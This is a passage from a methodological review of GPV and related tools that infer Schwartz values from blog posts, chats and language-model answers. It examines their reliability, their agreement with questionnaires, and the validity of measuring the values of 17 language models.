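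Some of the difference for tradition is probably real, since religious and non-religious bloggers are likely to write about it in opposite ways. Tradition was also the most stable value when Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared bloggers' word counts from one year to the next. For the other values, especially stimulation and self-direction, the stability figure is almost no help in judging whether bloggers differ reliably from one another.

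A sign is also a crude summary of a score. Suppose four bloggers have security scores of .90, .80, .70 and .60 in the first half of their posts and .70, .85, .70 and .75 in the second half. All eight scores are positive, so the signs agree perfectly. But the correlation between the halves is zero, so a researcher couldn't use the first-half scores to predict which blogger would be the most security-minded in the second half.

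### A profile that every model shares

In their later paper, on GPLA, Ye and colleagues measured 17 language models with two sets of prompts. One set came from the original GPV study and consists of questions GPT-4o wrote to bring out values. The other came from SALAD-Bench, a safety test, and consists of red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers. For each model, they correlated the two resulting profiles of value scores. The average correlation was .87, which they take as evidence of high consistency.

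The prompts differ far more than two halves of a questionnaire would, so the test is demanding in that respect. Correlations range from .186 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to .985 for Llama-2-7B. The median is .945 (own calculation).

But the correlation is calculated across values within one model, so it can be high even if the models don't differ from one another. A model's score on a value has three parts: the average score across models, this model's departure from that average, and error. If the second part is zero, all models have the same true profile. If differences between the values then account for 87% of the variance in each measured profile and error accounts for 13%, each model's two profiles will correlate at about .87, the same as the published figure, even though the scores contain no information about what distinguishes any particular model.

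The scores in the original GPV paper suggest that models do share most of their profile. On Schwartz's ten values, the scores of InternLM2-7B, from a Chinese laboratory, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo correlate at .98. Across all 17 models, differences between the values account for about 93% of the variation in scores, and the other 7% includes all differences between models and all error (own calculations). The share may be different for the .87, which concerns the five factors of the value system that GPLA produced rather than Schwartz's values.

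One way to allow for the shared profile is to compare different models across the two prompt sets, for example GPT-4 Turbo on the first with InternLM2 on the second. If such pairs correlated at .85 on average, a model's scores on the two sets would be only slightly more alike than those of two different models. Another is to subtract the average profile for each prompt set and correlate what remains, much as Ponizovskiy and colleagues removed the typical ranking of values.

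Ye and colleagues also found that more consistent models tend to be safer, with a correlation of .73 between a model's consistency and its SALAD-Bench safety score. This correlation depends on three models with low consistency and low safety: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-1.8B. Among the other 14, it is −.03 (own calculation). The three may be less safe because their values shift between prompts, or they may just be weak models that score poorly on both measures.

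### Splitting an author's text in half

A split-half test is the most direct way to find out whether text scores separate people reliably. For GPV, a researcher would divide each blogger's posts into two piles, score the piles separately, and correlate the two sets of scores across bloggers, one value at a time. Because each pile holds only half of the text, the researcher would then estimate the reliability of the full text with the Spearman–Brown formula:

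reliability = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlate at .60, the estimate for the whole is .75. GPV's benevolence scores would be hard to test in this way, because the average blog has fewer than two scored pairs for that value.

Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, ran split-half tests on text about depression and worry. These states change more quickly than values, but the problem of getting a stable score from free text is much the same. Their data came from 145 people, most of whom took part twice, two weeks apart. Participants described how they had felt over the past two weeks by choosing words from a list or by writing single words, phrases or a paragraph.

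A language model converts each response into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers defined a line in the same space, for example from depressed to happy, and a response's score is its position along that line. They drew three lines for each state, one from single words and two from questionnaire items. To test reliability, they split each response in half, with the odd-numbered words, phrases or sentences in one half and the even-numbered ones in the other. The table shows the range of reliabilities across the three lines, after the Spearman–Brown correction.

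| Response | Depression | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from a list | .79–.89 | .84–.85 |
| Written words | .81–.86 | .80–.83 |
| Written phrases | .74–.84 | .80–.86 |
| Paragraph, scored as a whole | .21–.55 | .48–.61 |
| Paragraph, average of sentence scores | .49–.74 | .77–.86 |

Paragraphs scored as a whole are the least reliable and agree least with questionnaires. Their correlations with a standard depression scale range from .13 to .59, compared with .82 to .87 for chosen words, after correction for the scale's unreliability. A paragraph can mix good days with bad ones, and a single vector doesn't separate them. Scoring each sentence and averaging the results recovers much of the loss. This is encouraging for GPV, which also scores small units before averaging.

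GPV's task is harder, however, because bloggers choose their own subjects, whereas Luongo and colleagues asked everyone the same question. Alternate sentences from a paragraph also share a topic and mood and were written in one sitting, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that the person would write something similar next month. Values should last, so a better test would put whole posts from different months in each half. The closest existing result is the low retest correlation of the PVD's scores for bloggers. GPV's original study doesn't report a comparable figure.

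### Prompts, raters and repeated answers

Researchers can give a language model the same prompt many times to see how much its scores vary, which is hard to do with people. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Ye and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word. This makes their results easier to reproduce but hides how much the scores would vary in ordinary use. Researchers can't have bloggers write the same posts afresh, but they can still repeat the measurement, for example by running the parser again on the same posts or by moving the points where the program cuts them into chunks.

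Scores also depend on the rater. ValueLlama outputs the same probabilities every time for the same perception, so running it twice doesn't test whether its ratings are sound. The researcher needs a second rater, preferably one with different training, and should check whether both rank the subjects in the same order.

A larger study can examine all of these influences together. Psychologists call the approach generalizability theory. Each subject answers several prompts, several raters score every answer, and a statistical model divides the variance in the scores. Some of it comes from lasting differences between subjects. Some arises because particular subjects respond unusually to particular prompts, or because a rater favours certain subjects' style. The reliability of a subject's average score for one value is then

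V(subject) / [V(subject) + V(subject × prompt)/p + V(subject × rater)/r + V(rest)/(p × r)],

where V stands for variance, p is the number of prompts and r the number of raters. A prompt that raises everyone's score equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the order of the subjects unchanged.

With invented variances of .04 for subject, .12 for subject × prompt, .02 for subject × rater and .06 for the rest, one prompt and one rater give a reliability of .17. Ten prompts raise it to .51 and a hundred raise it to .65. With a single rater it can't go above .67, because adding prompts doesn't average out the rater's bias towards certain subjects. Four raters and ten prompts give .68, slightly above that limit.

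Such a study is easier with models than with bloggers because every model can answer the same prompts. Each blogger writes different posts, so a difference in topic may look like a difference in values. The study would also help test Ye and colleagues' suggestion that language models, unlike people, may not have a single stable set of values and need to be measured separately in each context. If they are right, a large subject × prompt variance would reflect how models behave rather than a fault in GPV. An overall score for a model would then mean little unless the researcher also reported which prompts were used.

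### Models that repeat themselves exactly

A model can repeat its answers perfectly, but that doesn't show how they relate to human values. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 35 people and 12 language models the same 140 moral statements to sort by priority. In this task, called a Q-sort, participants place the statements in nine columns from −4 to +4. Each column takes a fixed number, from eight at either end to 28 in the middle, so nobody can rate everything as important. The models ranked all 140 statements, and a program assigned the ranks to columns. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7. The task is structured rather than free text, but it separates repeatability from validity unusually clearly.

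Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B each gave the same ranking in every run at both temperatures. At temperature 0, Gemini-2.5-Pro's runs correlated at .997, while GPT-5.1's correlated at only .473. Models were also compared with people on which statements tend to go together in their sorts. Gemini-2.5-Pro's pattern matched the human pattern at .065, where 1 would be a perfect match, and GPT-5.1's matched at .372. The two Qwen models have no score because their runs don't differ, which leaves no pattern to compare.

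Zheng and colleagues conclude that repeatability and similarity to humans are separate properties. This is right in principle, but their measure of similarity exaggerates the contrast because it derives a model's pattern from differences between its ten runs and the human pattern from differences between people. If a model hardly varies between runs, the only differences left to analyse are a few statements that swapped places. More repeatable models score lower on similarity to humans, with a correlation of −.82 both among the nine models with a score at temperature 0 and among the ten with a score at 0.7 (own calculations).

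In the same study, the human sorts fell into three shared viewpoints, which the team named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The team correlated each model's average ranking with all three and kept the highest correlation. Across the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median was .143 and the maximum .332. These include the two Qwen models, which shows that a model can produce the same ranking ten times and still bear little resemblance to any of the human viewpoints. A model that listed the statements in the order of the prompt would also produce identical rankings every time.

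Rewording the instructions greatly changed the rankings from GPT-5.1, the only model tested this way. Its rankings, averaged over three runs for each wording, correlated across wordings at .099 at temperature 0 and .302 at temperature 0.7. If they differed only by chance, two such averages should correlate at about .74, based on how closely single runs agreed under the original wording (own calculation). The wording must therefore account for most of the disagreement between the rankings. GPT-5.1 was also the least repeatable of the 12 models, so the others might be less sensitive to wording.

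*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports steadier results. Eight models took two surveys ten times each. The first has 18 items about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and the second has 42 questions on topics such as human nature, truth and morality. Both surveys cover beliefs about the world rather than values, although some questions in the second come close to values. Each model's answers varied little across repeats of the first survey. The models also differed reliably from one another on both surveys, though less so on the second.

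Changing the context affected answers more than repeating the questions did, so ten consistent answers to an unchanged prompt don't show that a model will answer the same way in another context. Telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant barely shifted its answers to the first survey but shifted many answers to the second. A 171-word prompt based on contemplative ideas, such as mindfulness and boundless care, shifted more than half of the positions in the second survey.

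In another experiment, Lopez-Sola and colleagues had six of the models hold long conversations with copies of themselves and then take the surveys again. Average scores rose on all four scales of the first survey, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. The conversations therefore changed how bleak a model's outlook appeared but had little effect on which models appeared bleaker than others.

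## Do the scores for people agree with older psychological instruments?

Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 791 blogs to test whether it measures people's values. They checked whether the scores form Schwartz's value circle, agree with the PVD, and differ between men and women as expected from surveys. They conclude that GPV passes all three tests, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

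The blogs come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a collection of 9,660. Ye and colleagues kept a blog only if it gave the author's gender, had more than 1,000 words and contained no web links, smileys, asterisks or stray formatting codes. Only 8% met these criteria.

This rule favours short blogs. If one post in 20 contains a forbidden string, a blog with ten posts has a 60% chance of being kept, but a blog with a hundred posts has only a 0.6% chance (own calculation). The filter therefore tends to remove the bloggers who wrote the most text, whose scores would be the most reliable. It also removes everyone who ever typed a smiley, and they may differ from other bloggers in other ways.

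### Do the scores form a circle?

Ye and colleagues calculated how similar the bloggers' scores were for each pair of values, then drew the usual map, with similar values close together. Values from the same higher-order group were mostly near one another, and opposing groups were farther apart. The main exception was conservation (security, conformity and tradition), which stood apart from the other three groups, although Schwartz's circle places it next to self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Ye and colleagues suggest that the values people report may differ from those they show in their writing.

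The way they calculated similarity offers a simpler explanation. The main text of the paper refers to correlations, but the appendix describes cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are blogger i's scores on two values. A correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each value's average across all bloggers. Without that step, two values look similar merely because most bloggers support both, even if the bloggers who score high on one are no more likely to score high on the other.

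Suppose two values both average +.80 with a standard deviation of .30, and their scores have a correlation of 0. Their cosine similarity is .88. If the second value instead averages −.42 with a standard deviation of .50, the correlation is still 0, but the cosine similarity falls to −.60 (own calculations). On the map, the first pair would be almost on top of each other and the second pair far apart.

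The figure of −.42 is roughly the real average for conformity, the only one of the ten values that the bloggers opposed more often than they supported. Tradition and security had the next largest shares of opposition. Conservation may therefore stand apart because bloggers oppose it more often, rather than because of how one person's priorities fit together. Subtracting the averages and redrawing the map would test this explanation.

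Ye and colleagues judged the maps by eye. The map of the four higher-order groups is a lenient test because four items can form only three different circles, so a random arrangement has a one-in-three chance of placing the right groups opposite each other (own calculation). The map of ten values is a stricter test, although part of the expected pattern may come from the rater.

### Two tools, one set of blogs

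The paper tests concurrent validity by comparing its scores with those from the PVD. The table shows the correlations for the four higher-order groups, with matching pairs in bold.

| PVD score | GPV self-transcendence | GPV conservation | GPV openness to change | GPV self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | **.04** | .01 | −.03 | −.06 |
| Conservation | −.05 | **.07** | .03 | −.03 |
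| Openness to change | −.03 | −.14 | **.04** | −.06 |
| Self-enhancement | −.07 | −.03 | .05 | **.09** |

With 791 cases, a correlation has to reach about .07 to differ from zero by the usual standard (own calculation). Only self-enhancement clearly reaches that threshold, and conservation falls just short before rounding. Even for self-enhancement, one score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

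Still, the matching correlation is the highest in every row. The strongest correlation, −.14, is also in the expected direction, as bloggers who use many openness words tend to score lower on conservation in GPV. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are not strong but regard the pattern as support for GPV's validity.

The results for the ten separate values are less orderly. The matching correlations average .07 (own calculation) and range from near zero for power and hedonism to .14 for achievement. The three strongest correlations in the table are all −.15, and two of them contradict the theory because they are between values that are neighbours in the circle. Bloggers who use more security words score lower on tradition, and those who use more conformity words score lower on benevolence. Some values also have scores for only some of the blogs, so their correlations must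 be larger to be reliable.

GPV's agreement with the PVD mostly falls below the .1 to .2 that, as Demetriou and colleagues note, earlier researchers accepted as moderate evidence for a dictionary. That level should have been easier to reach here than when Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared the PVD with questionnaires. GPV and the PVD scored the same blogs, so differences between what people write and how they rate themselves could not have lowered the correlation.

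### What could explain the disagreement?

Ye and colleagues argue that GPV detects values that a word count misses. In their example, a teacher's praise pleases the pupil, but the PVD misses the pupil's concern for achievement. The PVD also counts "friendly" and "goal", although both words describe the pupil's deskmate. GPV avoids this mistake because its parser looks for statements about the author.

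The example is convincing, but Ye and colleagues chose it to illustrate GPV's advantages, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Other studies suggest they are common. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) applied a values dictionary to the items of the PVQ, each written to express one value. For six of the ten values, every word the dictionary recognised counted towards the right value. But for security, only 9 of 14 did, and for universalism, only 11 of 17. For instance, the word "weak" counted towards power in an item about universalism.

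Trained models can recognise values in labelled texts better than the PVD does. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) compared the PVD with BERT, an earlier type of language model, which they had trained to recognise Schwartz's values. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of labelled values a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. BERT scored .79 and the PVD .57. BERT had been trained on other texts from the same two collections, so the gap might be smaller on texts from elsewhere.

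The two tools also measure different things by design, since the PVD counts mentions of a value and GPV averages support for it. Someone who attacks religious tradition in every post should score high on tradition in the PVD and low in GPV. Their scores could therefore have a correlation near zero even if both tools worked perfectly.

A researcher could separate these explanations with the existing data. If the PVD's scores agreed well with the number of perceptions GPV finds for each value, the tools would be detecting the same topics and differing only on whether the text supports or opposes a value. Readers could also judge the posts on which the tools disagree most, without knowing which tool gave which score. Until someone does this, the low correlations could equally mean that GPV is good and the PVD is poor, or the reverse.

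### Men, women and missing questionnaires

To test predictive validity, Ye and colleagues compared male and female bloggers. Schwartz and Tammy Rubel had found that men give higher priority to power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction, and women to benevolence and universalism. GPV's averages differed in the expected direction for all seven values. If the values were independent, this would happen by chance once in 128 times (own calculation), but they overlap, so the real probability is higher. GPV did better than the PVD on universalism, since women in the PVD study used fewer universalism words than men.

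An average over hundreds of people can be accurate even when the individual scores are not, because individual errors largely cancel out. A bathroom scale that is wrong by up to ten kilos in either direction would still show that men weigh more than women on average, but it couldn't reliably track one person's weight during a diet. The comparison so far supports using GPV for groups more than for individuals. As in the PVD study, gender is not a later outcome, so the comparison also doesn't test whether the scores predict one.

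The biggest gap in the evidence is that the bloggers never completed a values questionnaire. Ye and colleagues could compare GPV only with the PVD, which agrees only weakly with self-ratings. The correlations are too low to show how well GPV would agree with a questionnaire. A correlation of .06 between GPV and the PVD and one of .16 between the PVD and self-ratings are compatible with any correlation between GPV and self-ratings from −.98 to +.99 (own calculation).

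The original paper compared GPV with self-report questionnaires only for language models. Its human evidence consists of the 791 blogs, whose writers took no part in the research. Zhang and colleagues later describe the evidence more generously, writing that GPV "has been extensively tested with real human subjects" and that it reports people's values accurately and reliably. They also say it has better stability and construct validity than human self-reports.

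### Twenty people and a chatbot

Very few studies have compared the values a language model infers from people's writing with the same people's answers to the PVQ. The most direct comparison is in *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), which recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Their backgrounds ranged from Mongolian to Danish. Each chatted with "Day", a chatbot that played a curious friend, in at least six sessions over one to seven weeks. Day's instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about their work, friends, hobbies and worries.

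Participants also completed the 57-item PVQ. A language model read each person's chats and answered the same 57 items on that person's behalf. Its answers were identical to the participant's 30.1% of the time and within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about .58 across values, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well a guess would do. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 4 would be within one point half the time. Real answers tend to cluster, so a good guess would do better. The ranking that most people share also raises the .58, as it raised the PVD's agreement with questionnaires.

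Yun and colleagues also report a weighted kappa for each of the 19 values. This statistic penalises large errors more than small ones, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows a selection of these kappas.

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | .41 |
| Stimulation | 61.9% | .37 |
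| Tradition | 54.0% | .15 |
| Power over resources | 49.2% | .11 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | .08 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | .01 |

For self-direction of thought, three-quarters of the answers are within one point, yet agreement is no better than chance. This is probably because nearly everyone values thinking for themselves, so a model can come close by giving everyone a high score without telling people apart. The average kappa across all 19 values is .25 (own calculation), which is better than chance but far too low for the model to replace the questionnaire.

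The sample of 20 people is far too small to settle the question, because a correlation for a single value has to reach about .44 to differ significantly from zero (own calculation). The published percentages are also all multiples of 1/63, which fits three items and 21 people, one more than the study reports (own calculation).

The model's explanations of its answers show where it went wrong. It gave one participant 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security because the subject had never come up, but he had given himself 5. It gave another participant 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, but he had also given himself 5. A third participant had said she felt embarrassed to exist, which the model took as a strong wish to avoid being shamed by others and scored 6. She gave herself 3 and explained that she didn't much care what other people thought.

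GPV would avoid the first kind of error because it leaves a value unmeasured if nothing in the text bears on it, though the profile is then incomplete. It could still make the other two errors, since both come from reading too much into a remark. Yun and colleagues didn't test GPV itself, however. They asked a model to fill in the questionnaire directly instead of scoring perceptions and averaging them.

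### Near misses

Other comparisons between text and questionnaires lack text written by the respondents themselves. *EAVIT* (2025), which presents a system for identifying values in text, reports high consistency between the system's results and answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The survey answers came from real people, but the texts came from simulated individuals giving their views on 20 social topics, so the result doesn't show that the system can recover values from what survey respondents would have written.

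*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) used real Reddit posts but compared groups rather than individuals. Across 32 countries, the values inferred from posts had an average rank correlation of −.03 with questionnaire results. Within the United States, states whose forums discussed tradition more tended to be more religious, with a correlation of .63. The paper suggests that Reddit users may differ from survey respondents. This is plausible because a country's Reddit users are mostly not the people who answered its survey, so even a perfect text measure might not match the survey results.

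In a further experiment, van der Meer and colleagues included self-reported value profiles from 26 annotators who had said whether they agreed with Reddit comments. The commenters hadn't reported their own values, so the study can't show whether the profiles inferred for them were accurate either.

### Is self-report the right standard?

When a text measure disagrees with a questionnaire, the text measure may be right. Ye and colleagues argue that self-reports suffer from response biases and don't capture how people really behave, and some of Yun and colleagues' participants described problems with their own answers. One realised she had misread several questions. Another, who is Korean, attributed her many middling answers to a cultural habit and thought the model's more opinionated answers might be better. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 5 of the 20 chose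 the one based on their chats over the one based on their own answers.

Fifteen chose their own, though. People's later reactions to the model's answers are not an independent check, because a fluent account of why someone holds a value can persuade that person without being true. The participant with the low security score began to doubt his own answer after reading the model's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

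*Value Portrait* defends self-report as the most practical standard available. It argues that people don't always act on their values, so their behaviour can mislead an observer. The PVQ's indirect questions should also make people less tempted to give socially desirable answers. The paper accepts that people may lack insight into their own values but still treats their PVQ scores as the ground truth.

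Random error in the questionnaire cannot easily explain very low correlations. Such error limits the questionnaire's correlation with any other measure to the square root of its reliability. For the 57-item PVQ, with an average reliability of .77, the limit is .88, and even for the 21-item version it is .75 (own calculations). The limit can be much lower for particular values. In Yun and colleagues' sample, the three items on self-direction of thought had a reliability of only .18, for a limit of .42, so random error may be part of the explanation there.

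The second is the correlation of .66 that Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite between people's own rankings and those made by people close to them. Friends may share some of a person's illusions, but agreement this strong would be surprising if self-reports were mostly wrong. Friends also know far more about someone than a blog reveals, which suggests that the text is missing information.

*The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) is mainly about missing information. The researchers work at Dimension Labs and used its text-analysis platform. About 10,000 baseball fans rated a visit to the ballpark from 0 to 10 and described it in their own words, and a language model predicted each rating from the description. The best combination of model and instructions came within one point of the fan's rating 69% of the time. Across the more capable set-ups, agreement was 83% to 86%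 when the text was clearly positive, but only 42% to 44% when it mentioned only problems such as queues or parking.

Hong and colleagues explain that people write about whatever stood out but weigh everything up when they give a rating. A fan may describe a long queue and still give the day a 9 because of the game. Better instructions improved agreement by only two percentage points, and a newer model didn't help. The overall figure is less impressive because about half the fans gave a 9 or 10, so always guessing 9 would also be within one point at least half the time (own calculation).

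Something similar may happen with values. A blogger may complain about her boss for months and barely mention the children she keeps the job for. But unlike a fan's rating of the day, which is true by definition, a person's report of her own values can be mistaken. The best study would therefore compare text scores with several standards. Each writer would complete the PVQ twice, a few weeks apart, and a close friend would complete it about the writer. If the text scores matched the friend's answers but not the writer's, the case for text would be much stronger.

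### How much must an author write?

The answer depends less on the number of words than on how often each value comes up. If the scores of two statements by the same person about the same value correlate at r across people, the Spearman–Brown formula extends to an average over k statements:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nobody has published r for GPV. If it were .10, a reliability of .70 would require 21 scored statements per value. To produce 21, an author would need to write just over 1.5 times as much as the average blogger for stimulation and about 11 times as much for benevolence (own calculations).

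Van der Meer and colleagues built value profiles from 11.4 million comments by 19,000 Reddit users, about 600 comments each (own calculation), and tested whether people with different values disagreed more often. Most of their 100 tests favoured no link. Every test that clearly supported a link included only users with at least ten posts that touched on a value. They take this as a sign that sparse profiles are unreliable. However, four of the five minimums they tried were ten or higher, so a handful of positive results could easily all have come from those tests by chance.

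Researchers may need much less text from each person if they ask the right question. The PVD agreed better with self-ratings for essays on set topics than for Facebook updates, and Luongo and colleagues needed only a few words per person after asking directly about depression. To measure values, a researcher could ask people what they would give up for their family, or when they last broke a rule. But people who know what the researcher wants to learn can choose how to present themselves, and avoiding this is one of the main reasons for using existing text.

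## What happens when the same language models are measured in three ways?

Ye and colleagues had no questionnaire answers from their bloggers, but most language models will fill in a questionnaire when prompted. The team measured the values of 17 models from 2023 and 2024 using a self-report, ValueBench and GPV, and concluded that GPV gives the most valid results. Six of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen1.5 series, so the sample is less varied than 17 unrelated models would be.

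The comparison covers four value systems. The first is Schwartz's, whose questionnaire is the 40-item PVQ. The second is the Values Survey Module (VSM) of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which has six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. The third is the Life Values Inventory (LVI), which has 14 values, including creativity and financial prosperity. The fourth is a questionnaire on the need for cognitive closure, a preference for order, predictability and quick decisions.

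### One value, three questions

The table shows how each tool might measure self-direction. The questionnaire item comes from the 57-item PVQ, the request for advice is an invented example in ValueBench's style, and the dilemma paraphrases one that Ye and colleagues used.

| Tool | What the model is asked | What is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How much is this person like you? "It is important to him to form his views independently." | The number the model chooses |
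| ValueBench | Should I form my views independently? | How far the advice leans towards "yes" |
| GPV | Your team has a plan for a project, but you would do it differently. Do you go your own way or go along with them, and why? | Every perception in the answer |

Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ValueBench*, designed the second method because they thought questionnaires suit language models badly. Models trained to deny having psychological traits often refuse to rate themselves, and users rarely ask them to. People do ask chatbots whether they should do something, and the advice may affect them. GPT-4 Turbo therefore rewrites each questionnaire item as a yes-or-no question from someone seeking advice. The model under test answers in at most 50 words, and GPT-4 Turbo rates the answer from 0 for "no" to 10 for "yes". If an item opposes its value, the program subtracts the rating from 10.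 A value's score is the average over its items.

Ren and colleagues checked the ratings on 100 pairs of differently rated answers to the same question. Human judges agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on which answer should score higher in 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting statements as questions is harder to defend. One example in the instructions turns "I dislike unpredictable situations" into "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?", which hardly anyone would ask. Another example is a question about whether a consistent routine will help the user enjoy life. A model may answer yes on the basis that routines help most people, whatever priority it gives to order.

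For GPV, GPT-4o wrote five open-ended questions for each value. It was instructed to pose dilemmas, because direct questions tend to draw generic or flattering answers, and to make the model being measured justify its choice. GPV then scored the answers in the same way as the blogs.

The three tools differ in both their questions and their scoring, so it is hard to say what causes a difference in their results. The dilemma in the table, for example, asks a model to choose between self-direction and conformity. A model that argues for going its own way will probably score higher on self-direction and lower on conformity. The value circle predicts this pattern, but the way the question is framed could also produce it. Scoring ValueBench's answers with GPV would help to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the scoring.

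### A model that answers 5 to almost everything

The appendix to the GPV paper gives every model's scores. The table shows the scores of Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small model, on Schwartz's ten values. Self-report scores have a maximum of 1, ValueBench scores range from 0 to 10, and GPV scores range from −1 to +1.

| Value | Self-report | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | .83 | 6.75 | +.98 |
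| Achievement | .83 | 4.00 | +.95 |
| Stimulation | .83 | 3.00 | +.85 |
| Security | .83 | 9.00 | +.82 |
| Universalism | .83 | 7.50 | +.78 |
| Self-direction | .83 | 8.25 | +.66 |
| Power | .83 | 2.33 | +.45 |
| Hedonism | .83 | 5.33 | +.44 |
| Tradition | .67 | 4.75 | +.25 |
| Conformity | .83 | 4.00 | −.23 |

A self-report score of .83 corresponds to an average answer of 5 on the PVQ's six-point scale (own calculation). The model apparently gave this answer to nearly every item, including those on conflicting values. On the LVI, it gave the highest possible rating to all 14 values. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Yi-6B did the same, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored .60 on all 14.

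Centring, which subtracts the model's average from its score on each value, can't recover priorities from such answers. It leaves +.02 on nine values and −.14 on tradition (own calculation), so the entire profile depends on slightly lower answers to the few tradition items.

GPV and ValueBench both distinguish between the model's values but rank them differently. Achievement is second in GPV and tied for seventh in ValueBench, and the two rankings correlate at only .16 (own calculation). The wider spread of GPV's scores therefore doesn't show that they are accurate. Some of them also rest on little evidence. Across the 17 models, GPV scored 7,188 pairs for achievement but only 201 for power, or about 12 per model (own calculation).

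The disagreement about achievement may come partly from how it is defined. The PVQ and the LVI each include a value called achievement, and ValueBench scores the two separately because their items differ. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, gets 4.75 on the PVQ's version and 9.67 on the LVI's. In Schwartz's system, achievement involves having others recognise one's success, which a chatbot may be less likely to recommend than hard work. GPV gives its rater only the word "achievement", so both versions get the same score, +.97.

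Not every model gives flat answers. In GPT-4 Turbo's self-report, benevolence and self-direction get .88 and power gets .17, the lowest possible score. The self-report's ranking of values correlates at .70 with ValueBench's and .49 with GPV's (own calculations). Part of this agreement may come from the profile that most models share. The tools still disagree sharply on stimulation, which ranks eighth in the self-report and ties for first in GPV.

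Two models gave few or no usable answers to the PVQ. Vicuna-7B has no score for any of the ten values, and Gemma-2B has a score only for tradition. Most PVQ results therefore cover at most 15 models, while GPV has scores for all 17.

### Neighbours and opposites

Ye and colleagues tested construct validity by treating each model as one subject and calculating the correlations between Schwartz's values. In Schwartz's theory, neighbouring values on the circle should correlate positively and opposite values negatively. The self-report and ValueBench gave almost entirely positive correlations, which Ye and colleagues attribute to response bias, since some models give higher ratings or more supportive advice than others whatever the value. They report that these correlations still didn't match the theory after the scores were centred, and that GPV's correlations came closer to it.

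They present these results as coloured grids without summary figures. The next table gives averages calculated from the published scores (own calculations). "Neighbours" are the ten pairs of adjacent values in the order used so far, and "opposites" are the five pairs farthest apart, such as universalism and power. The ValueBench row leaves out Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

| Scores | Models | Neighbours | Opposites |
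|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 15 | .45 | .51 |
| Self-report, centred | 15 | −.11 | .17 |
| ValueBench | 16 | .51 | .46 |
| GPV | 17 | .34 | −.23 |

In the self-report, opposite values correlate slightly more strongly than neighbouring ones. The opposites tradition and stimulation, for example, correlate at .88. Centring lowers both average correlations, but the average for opposites remains higher, contrary to the theory. ValueBench barely separates neighbours from opposites. GPV is the only tool that clearly separates them, and Ye and colleagues are right that it comes closest to the theory.

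The match is still rough. Tradition and hedonism are almost opposite each other on the circle, yet their GPV scores correlate at +.56. Power and benevolence, which the paper gives as an example of a negative correlation, correlate at +.19. Universalism and benevolence are neighbours but correlate at −.21 (own calculations). With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about .48 to differ from zero by the usual standard (own calculation), so only the correlation between tradition and hedonism clearly contradicts the circle.

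Ye and colleagues suggest that GPV may do better because ValueLlama learned in training how values relate to one another. They count this as an advantage, since it makes the measurements more coherent. But it also weakens the test, because a rater that has learned that supporting tradition usually means opposing stimulation can produce the expected pattern even if the models' priorities don't follow it.

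### Four pairs that should agree

The second test uses pairs of values from different systems that should be positively correlated in theory.

| Pair | Self-report | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | .09 | −.17 | .65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | .21 | −.38 | .61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | .30 | −.30 | .65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | .22 | .79 | .38 |
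| Average | .21 | −.01 | .57 |

GPV has the highest correlation for three pairs, all above .48. ValueBench's is clearly the highest for the fourth, where GPV's correlation of .38 could be due to chance. None of the self-report's correlations is large enough to be reliable.

GPV's success on one pair, individualism and self-direction, depends on a single model, Vicuna-7B, which has by far the lowest GPV scores on both. Without it, the pair's correlation falls from .61 to −.04, and GPV's average over the four pairs falls to about .44 (own calculations). Vicuna-7B is one of the two models without PVQ scores, so it couldn't affect the self-report correlation for the same pair.

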